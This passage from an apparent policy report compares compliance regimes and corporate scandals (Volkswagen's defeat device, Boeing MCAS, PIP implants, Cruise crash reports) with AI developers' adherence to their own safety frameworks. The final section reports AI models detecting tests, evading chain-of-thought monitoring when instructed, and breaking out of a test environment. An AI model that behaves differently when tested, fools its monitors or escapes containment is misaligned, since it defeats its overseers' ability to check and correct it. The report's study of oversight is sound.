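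It is less clear whether public tracking helped. In December 2015 the news site STAT named leading universities and companies that had failed to report results, and when it repeated its analysis two years later, reporting had improved considerably. But the 2016 rule took effect between the two analyses, so the rule may have caused the improvement instead of the publicity. In February 2018 Goldacre's group launched a website that names every overdue trial and adds up the fines the government could have collected. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found no improvement in compliance after July 2018. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't rule out that compliance would have fallen without the website. Even with the website, most trials were not reported on time.

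A tracker's count of violations also depends on which trials the law covers. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials with no results in the registry more than 13 months after they finished. The tracker showed only four as violations of American law. Most of the others were outside the law's scope, but the tracker also left out older trials, which a federal court had brought under the reporting duty in February 2020. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* found results for only 73 of 243 trials (30%), but the law didn't cover all of them. Treating the 30% as a compliance rate would be the same mistake as concluding that 95% of New York employers broke Local Law 144.

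Compliance was much better when a company needed the FDA's approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials that supported approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs between 2005 and 2014. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials covered by the 2007 law, but for only 10 of the 101 it didn't cover. Before the law, 10 of 29 trials with unfavorable or unclear results stayed unpublished, and journals presented another seven misleadingly. There were only six such trials afterward, and all were published in journals, one with a misleading interpretation.

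Six trials are too few to show that the law ended this bias, and the study leaves out drugs that never won approval, whose sponsors may have had less reason to report. But the result differs greatly from the 41% in the broader study. One likely reason is that the FDA already has the results of these trials when it approves a drug, so a company gains little by hiding them and risks annoying an agency whose decisions it depends on.

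The results that sponsors do report may not be reliable. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with articles about the same late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. A discrepancy may be a harmless correction, and the comparison can't show which version is right. Sponsors can also delay the deadline by changing a trial's registry entry. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites an earlier finding that some sponsors left completed trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results.

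### Pollution on days without monitoring

To find out whether reports are true, researchers need a measurement that the reporting party doesn't control. Satellites provide one for air pollution.

Many American monitoring stations measure fine particles only once every six days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. A city whose readings are too high faces stricter federal requirements, so local governments and companies have a reason to keep the air clean on monitored days. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to estimate the particles in the air above the stations on both monitored and unmonitored days.

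The six-day schedule makes comparing monitored and unmonitored days nearly as good as an experiment. The monitored day falls once on each day of the week every 42 days, so monitored days don't differ systematically from the others in traffic or weather. Pollution should be the same on both, but Zou found that it was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The difference was largest when pollution was high and the city was most at risk of violating the standard. On monitored days, cities were also more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents and businesses to pollute less.

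An average difference of 1.6% is small, and most of the pollution was evidently there on monitored days too, but it is enough to help a city just above the limit. The readings are accurate for the days they cover, and issuing a warning is legal, so in this report's terms it is avoidance. The satellite data don't show which factories or officials were responsible.

### Automatic monitors in China

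Local officials in China used to report false air pollution readings to the central government, which considered the readings when judging the officials' performance. Starting in 2012, the government switched to automatic monitors that sent their data directly to Beijing.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometers wide, just before and just after each station switched to a new monitor. Because the stations switched on different dates, the comparison could be repeated 654 times. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that nothing else relevant changed abruptly on the same day. There was no reason for actual pollution to jump that day, so a sudden rise in the readings most likely means that pollution had been underreported.

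Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after the switch to automatic readings and stayed at the higher level. If the automatic readings are correct, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35/135, or 26%). Underreporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. People searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the false figures had probably led some people to protect themselves less than they would have wanted.

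This is a much larger effect than Zou's. The main difference is that Chinese officials could change the readings themselves, while American cities could only influence the air around an accurate monitor. Comparing readings before and after the switch can't show whether the air became cleaner. A reform that makes reports accurate will at first make performance look worse, so a regulator that judged it by the reported figures would conclude that it had failed.

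### Competing emissions testers

The Chinese officials were reporting on themselves, but an outside tester may also have a reason to please the party it tests. In many parts of the United States, car owners must have their cars' emissions tested at a private garage of their choice. A garage that fails too many cars may lose customers to a more lenient one.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which suggests that owners were looking for a garage that would pass their car. Where the state restricts test prices, garages can't compete by charging less, so leniency is one of the few advantages they can offer. New garages in these markets used leniency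 to win their first customers.

Unlike Zou, Bennett and colleagues had no separate measurement of each car's emissions. They had to infer leniency from pass rates, so the garages with many competitors might simply have tested cleaner cars. The fact that those garages lost more of the customers they failed makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The study also can't say which of the passes were fraudulent. (Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, were built to deceive even an honest tester.)

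The result supports the Gujarat researchers' decision to assign auditors at random. It also suggests a risk in expanding the market for AI audits while developers choose their own auditors. California's new registry may produce more auditors, and if developers mostly want a favorable report, competition among those auditors could make audits more lenient. The risk would be greatest if the state also capped audit fees.

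### Features that went with better compliance

None of these studies assigned companies to different laws at random, so they can't establish which features cause compliance. In the clinical trials that DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre followed, for instance, industry sponsors reported on time more often than universities, and sponsors with many trials reported on time much more often than those with few. Large companies may comply because they have staff for the paperwork or because they have more to lose. Either reason would also apply to large AI developers, but they may have stronger reasons to hide a bad result than universities, which may just forget to upload one.

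A public list of who must file a report seems to be the most useful feature for detecting violations. Researchers could calculate a compliance rate for clinical trials but not for Local Law 144 because only the trials had such a list. The New York and Illinois frontier laws will provide part of one, since large developers must file disclosure statements, but the statements identify companies, not the models they are training. A developer that abandons a model after a worrying test, or treats it as a minor upgrade, might leave no sign that a report is missing. An AI registry modeled on ClinicalTrials.gov would require developers to register each dangerous-capability test before running it, so that a missing result would be visible later.

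Such a registry could still end up like the one for clinical trials, where anyone can see which results are overdue but most sponsors face no penalty. The near-perfect reporting for approved drugs suggests making something the company wants, such as permission to sell the product, depend on the report. The American frontier laws don't do this, because a developer needs no approval to release a model. The European AI Office comes closer because it can require corrective measures, but only after it finds a problem.

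At least in China, no longer letting interested parties take the measurements had the largest measured effect on honesty. For AI, this would mean having a government laboratory rerun the developers' tests. Zou's results are another reason to keep the dates of such checks secret.

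## Case histories of evaded safety rules

Statistics can show that companies' reports are false, but they seldom show how a company falsified them or who knew. Four well-documented scandals provide more detail, because investigators could read internal messages and question employees. Some of the evidence comes from statements of facts that companies accepted in settlements. Companies negotiate these statements with prosecutors, so the statements may leave out other misconduct.

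### Volkswagen's diesel engines

An American dealer can't sell a new car model without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, the manufacturer measures the car's emissions by a published procedure and sends the agency the results. California's Air Resources Board issues its own certificate. The manufacturer must also describe and justify anything that changes how the car's emission controls work. The EPA doesn't certify cars with a "defeat device," which weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine.

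Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, applied in full from model year 2007. Its supervisors realized they couldn't design a diesel engine that met the new limits and attracted enough customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, whose facts Volkswagen accepted as true. Its subsidiary Audi had a similar problem with a larger engine, which needed a lot of urea solution to clean its exhaust properly. A bigger tank for the solution would have taken up trunk space.

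Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed, published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized this pattern and ran the emission controls at full strength during the test. On the road, the software switched to another mode, in which the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxide.

By 2012, parts were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving some cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed it so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. They also had the software monitor the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is being tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in older cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

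The EPA and the California Air Resources Board were supposed to catch this kind of cheating, but a car that can detect a test will pass it no matter how often they repeat it. When some Volkswagen engineers objected in 2006, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

Outside researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The researchers didn't need to know anything about the software to see that the difference between laboratory and road emissions required an explanation.

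Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and hid the cause for another 17 months. Its employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, while California ran more tests and asked more specific questions. Regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. The company admitted to the defeat device two weeks later, about nine years after a supervisor had approved it. Meanwhile, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents.

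Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company had already agreed to pay about $11 billion to compensate owners and offset the pollution. Together, these come to about $26,000 for each of the roughly 585,000 cars. Managers had some warning from an internal presentation in April 2014 that covered the potential fines per car, but they went on hiding the device. A large penalty may deter a company from starting a fraud, but it also gives a company already committing one a reason not to confess.

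Volkswagen also had to accept an outside monitor for three years. The Justice Department chose the monitor from three candidates Volkswagen proposed, and could have rejected all three. Volkswagen couldn't hire the monitor's firm for at least two years afterward. This arrangement gave the company less influence over the choice than Illinois's AI law, which lets developers pick their own auditors, but more than the random assignment in Gujarat.

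### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before an American airline can fly a new airplane model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to decide whether the model is airworthy and how much extra training its pilots need. Separate groups within the agency make the two decisions. The FAA delegates much of the certification work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf but are paid by the company.

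Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a rival's fuel-efficient airplane. The company wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need only "Level B" training, which they could complete in a few hours on a computer. A stricter level would have required flight simulator sessions, so airlines would have had to pay for simulators and take pilots off flights. In 2014 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, he would get the blame for costing the company tens of millions of dollars.

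The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and its nose tended to pitch up in sharp high-speed turns that airline pilots would not normally make. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down. In 2015 Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only in such turns. It later expanded the system to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016.

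In a 2021 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had then deceived the training group. In November 2016 the chief technical pilot noticed in a simulator that MCAS was operating at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Neither of them corrected the mistake. The chief pilot instead asked the FAA twice to leave MCAS out of its training report, on the grounds that it operated only outside normal flight. The FAA published the report in July 2017 without mentioning MCAS, and American airlines' manuals didn't mention it either. (A jury acquitted the chief pilot of fraud in 2022, so this account of his intentions rests on the company's admission.)

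The FAA could have noticed the problem, since one of its groups knew about the expansion and another was relying on the old description. An international panel of regulators reviewed the certification in 2019 and found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the documents it submitted, according to *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019). The panel also criticized the FAA's "limited involvement" and the "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who did delegated work, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019).

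The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but found that the process had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS and that the Boeing staff working on the FAA's behalf weren't independent enough. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argued that if a compliant airplane could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was flawed. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

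The airplane may have been compliant, but Boeing admitted that its dealings with the training group were fraudulent. Delegation and deception were separate problems. Engineers with more independence from Boeing might have asked harder questions about how MCAS worked, but they still might not have told the training group about the change, because nobody had clearly made that their job.

The training group learned of the expansion only after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. That was almost two years after the simulator session. Boeing began to revise MCAS, but the airplanes kept flying. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing another 157 people. MCAS had activated on both flights. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

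Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, less than a tenth of it as a criminal penalty. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) lists $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice determined that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal that December and dismissed the case in November 2025 at the department's request, so Boeing has no conviction for deceiving the FAA.

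### PIP breast implants

Under the European rules of the time, breast implants needed certification from a "notified body," a private company that a government had authorized to check medical devices. The manufacturer chose and paid the certifier, which reviewed the product's design documents and the factory's quality controls. The certifier could visit without warning, but the rules didn't require it to. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland.

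PIP's documents specified an approved medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a much cheaper homemade gel of industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered employees to hide the evidence before the inspectors came.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's implants or business records. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel.

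The fraud came to light after French surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. The French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved gel, and took the implants off the market. PIP had been using the gel for about a decade, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received its implants. The company went into liquidation, and in 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

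TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. The European court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and in 2021 an appeals court in Paris ruled that it had.

AI auditors in Illinois will be able to see more than PIP's certifier was required to check, but an auditor who asks only for the documents the company expects to show could still miss a similar fraud.

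### Cruise's crash reports

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, which dragged her about 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required a report within a day of such a crash, with a written description of what happened before, during and after it. An update was due after ten days. Cruise also needed a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate.

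Cruise was trying to expand, and early news stories wrongly blamed its car for the first impact. Executives felt "under siege" and focused on proving that the human driver had caused the crash. The dragging, which was the fault of Cruise's software, would have complicated that message.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, draws on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents. It found that over 100 employees had received information about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on October 3. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the crash in those meetings and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging. Connection problems interrupted the video in the NHTSA meeting and probably in the DMV meeting, but Cruise's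 employees still didn't mention the dragging.

That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA a written report that left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it said he hadn't known about it, but at least one of the lawyers he sent the draft to for approval did know. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for news, misunderstood a reply about the pedestrian's condition, and filed the same description again with a statement that there were no updates.

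NHTSA could have noticed the omission immediately, because Cruise had sent it the full video about an hour before the first report. City officials, who watched the video that afternoon without interruptions, asked right away whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. A NHTSA official raised the dragging with Cruise on October 13. The DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's permit on October 24. Cruise finally described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on November 3, after General Motors urged it to.

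Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

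Neither conclusion is fully reliable. To avoid a trial, a company may admit to more than a jury would have found, while a law firm has reasons to be gentle with its client. Quinn Emanuel also didn't interview any regulators. Its report is still harsh about many details, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing it. This suggests that a company's chosen examiner may be more useful for collecting facts than for judging them. The published version also had large redactions, and Stanford CIS (2024), a center at Stanford Law School, complained that they covered even the number of cameras on the car.

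Cruise paused its driverless service in all markets, and its chief executive and other senior leaders left (OPB, *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024). The company also recalled all 950 of its cars and paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, *NHTSA*, Associated Press, 2024). The criminal fine was $500,000. These penalties were small compared with the cost of losing permission to operate. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

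This case is the closest of the four to frontier AI because the best record of the incident was in the company's own data. California's SB 53 also relies on developers to describe their own incidents. NHTSA at least had the video, but an AI regulator that receives only a written summary would have nothing to compare it with. The law could therefore require developers to preserve the underlying logs and hand them over on request.

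### What the four cases have in common

| | Volkswagen | Boeing 737 MAX | PIP | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check | Laboratory emissions test | FAA decision based on information from Boeing | Visits by a private certifier | The company's own crash reports |
| The incentive | Selling diesels in the US | Cheaper pilot training for customers | Cheaper silicone | Protecting its reputation and expansion |
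| How the company defeated the check | Software recognized the test | Employees withheld a change to MCAS | Employees hid the unapproved gel | Reports left out the dragging |
| What exposed it | Road tests by outside researchers | A fatal crash | Surgeons' complaints, then a government inspection | Video, and contact between agencies |
| Time until exposure | About 9 years | About 2 years | About 10 years | Days to weeks |
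| Main consequences | About $15 billion in the US; six people indicted | $2.5 billion; worldwide grounding; no conviction | Liquidation; prison for the founder | $2 million in federal penalties; suspended permit |

In every case, employees knew about the problem before regulators did, and it was exposed by evidence that the company couldn't control or had already handed over, not by the check itself. The delay seems to have depended mainly on whether anyone outside the company had such evidence. Regulators had Cruise's video within hours, but Volkswagen had been selling its cars for years before anyone's road measurements attracted regulators' attention.

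The cases differ in how seriously the company broke the rules. Volkswagen and PIP planned their deception and kept it up for years. At Boeing and Cruise, employees learned that regulators had incomplete information and failed to correct it. An AI developer could easily face the second situation, for example if it discovered after a release that one of its published test results was wrong. A duty to correct earlier statements by a fixed deadline would make staying silent a clear violation.

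### Did the new rules work?

Europe responded to the Volkswagen scandal by requiring new models, from September 2017, to pass an emissions test in ordinary traffic with portable equipment, in addition to the laboratory test. The European Commission can now test cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Roadside measurements by the International Council on Clean Transportation and its partners have found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels certified under the road test than from earlier ones. This reform is the clearest success of the four and the one that most directly addressed how Volkswagen cheated, since its software depended on detecting when a car was being tested.

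The results of the aviation reforms are less clear. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, such as changes to flight control software, and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do work it delegates. The Department of Transportation's inspector general also made 14 recommendations and still lists two as open. One of them would require clearer procedures for the training group that Boeing deceived.

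In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing error, so the accident is little evidence of whether certification has improved. But a later audit found that weaknesses in the FAA's oversight made it less able to find and fix production problems at Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. The agency evidently still had trouble supervising a company that knew much more than it did.

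After the PIP scandal, the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices, which took effect in 2021. Certifiers must now make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test product samples. This would have made PIP's fraud harder to hide, but manufacturers can still go years between unannounced visits, and they still choose and pay their certifiers. The EU has postponed the deadlines for many older devices to as late as 2028, so it is too early to say whether the rules have reduced fraud.

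The reporting rule already required Cruise to describe what happened after the crash, so the case didn't reveal a gap in the rule. The settlement made the company set up a compliance program and report on it to prosecutors every year. General Motors closed the taxi service soon afterward, so nobody could see whether Cruise's crash reports would have improved.

### Are famous scandals a biased sample?

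These cases are famous because a check failed and the failure later became public. When a check works, such as when an engineer drops a dangerous design because it wouldn't pass, there is usually no scandal and often no record. Undiscovered frauds are also missing from the sample. Because it leaves out both the best and the worst results of regulation, we can't use it to estimate how often companies evade safety rules or how often they get caught.

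Commercial aviation shows that a scandal can mislead people about a whole field. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Flying had become about 39 times safer, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Flying is among the safest ways to travel, but someone who knew only about the MAX would probably conclude that aviation regulation doesn't work.

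Safety checks probably helped make flying safer. Manufacturers need approval before airlines can use a new model, independent investigators examine serious accidents and publish their findings, and regulators can ground an entire fleet. But engines, navigation and weather forecasting improved over the same decades, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. We can't separate these causes using the long-run record. It shows that extensive regulation is compatible with a very good safety record, even when regulators delegate much of the work to manufacturers.

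Case histories are better evidence of how evasion works than of how common it is. A single case can prove that a method is possible. The Volkswagen case, for example, proves that a product can recognize an official test and behave differently during it. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. A regulator can use such a case to design a check without knowing how common the method is.

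The frontier AI industry may find it harder than aviation to learn from its failures. An airline can't hide a crash, and investigators can recover the flight recorders even against the manufacturer's wishes. But if an AI developer conceals a bad test result and no accident follows, outsiders may never learn that there was anything to investigate.

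## How AI companies have followed their own published safety rules

AI developers have published many of their safety promises, so outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies did. Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that six of the Seoul signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had not.

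Five disputes concern companies that did publish their rules. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has documented all five and made most of the accusations. No court has ruled on any of them, though OpenAI faces a state lawsuit.

### A disputed reading: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including "High" and "Critical," and sets safeguards for each. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI may have violated SB 53,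 which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supports part of the accusation. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model only after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't stop a harmful action in progress. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a "Safeguards Report" on internal use, the document that explains how its safeguards limit a risk.

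OpenAI argues that the framework didn't require the safeguards. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous." It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model hadn't shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with the law.

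OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that tried to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company would probably need to carry out a long plan, and skill at hacking alone might not be enough. OpenAI itself disclosed the weakness of its monitoring. But it published its interpretation in the same document that announced the model, and the Midas Project argues that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous.

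OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. It also had no robust test of long-range autonomy, yet it concluded from substitute tests and expert judgment that the model lacked this capability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of its rules. The Midas Project adds that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

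The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Questions about whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules came up again in July 2026, after the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

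### Missing assessments: OpenAI's risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its official framework under SB 53. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (people being unable to direct, correct or shut down a model). For three of them, it defines tiers from 1 to 3. For example, a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it handles long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers).

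OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), it assigned no tiers in any of the system cards. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It said that the older Preparedness Framework, which it did apply to these models, is the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements.

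The new framework only partly supports the accusation. OpenAI doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It commits to reviewing the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, and to using them to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable." It defines no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory." But it commits to documenting the results of its risk assessments in model reports, which it equates with the transparency reports that California requires companies to publish. If OpenAI assigned tiers, it is hard to see why it left them out of the results. If it didn't, it may have skipped a step in its own procedure.

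The omission makes little difference for cybersecurity, because Tier 2 is defined much like the High level in the Preparedness Framework and readers can roughly convert one into the other. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which presumably corresponds to Tier 3.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, although it does cover AI that improves itself. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that the model could evade monitoring of its chain of thought when testers told it to, though it was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The ability to evade monitoring is part of the definition of Tier 2, but OpenAI did not say which tier it thought the evidence supported.

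### An old evaluation for a new product: Google's Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the existing Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

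The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to release. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card (Google's term for a system card). In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, so people had been using an unannounced frontier model for a week.

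That inference is plausible but unproven, and the case doesn't depend on it. Google's commitment concerns how much performance improves, and a jump from 31.1% to 84.6% seems material whichever model Deep Think was built on. The purpose of a new evaluation is to find out whether Deep Think was dangerous. The jump alone doesn't show that, since solving abstract puzzles is very different from helping to make a weapon. If Google did the further evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders can't check the results.

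### A threshold said not to apply: xAI's Grok Code Fast 1

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with an unusually clear rule. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Gallagher reports that about a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding.

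xAI had only just written the rule and could have included an exception for coding models, which a company might reasonably test differently from chatbots. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may matter more in a coding agent, because the agent acts on a computer and doesn't just answer questions. The release came before SB 53 took effect, so xAI broke at most a voluntary promise.

Stelling and colleagues describe another xAI case from the same summer. xAI's draft framework, published in February 2025, contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose cybersecurity results exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

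### Changed rules: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, often considered the strictest framework in the industry, committed the company to add specified safeguards or pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Stelling and colleagues, who had both documents, also judged the older policy more comprehensive. Anthropic's legally binding commitments were therefore vaguer than its voluntary ones.

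In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of the voluntary policy, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because crossing a threshold would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept going. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

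Karnofsky was defending the change, so he had a reason to emphasize the old policy's faults. But his account is useful evidence because few companies admit to this kind of pressure. It matches the race models, in which a developer that takes precautions alone falls behind. It also adds a step those models leave out, in which a company that measures its own AI system avoids a burdensome safeguard, without openly breaking any rule, by finding that the system falls short of the threshold.

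The previous version of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was already creating similar risks, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Version 3 extended this principle. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called the change part of a wider trend, and judged that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing an AI it considered highly dangerous.

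Anthropic did explain its reasons publicly and at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Google and xAI, which weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification. Google had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating" from its 2020–2024 pace, with doubling as an example. The new version dropped the example and the dates. Google also replaced three named oversight councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function." xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises and dropped its commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards.

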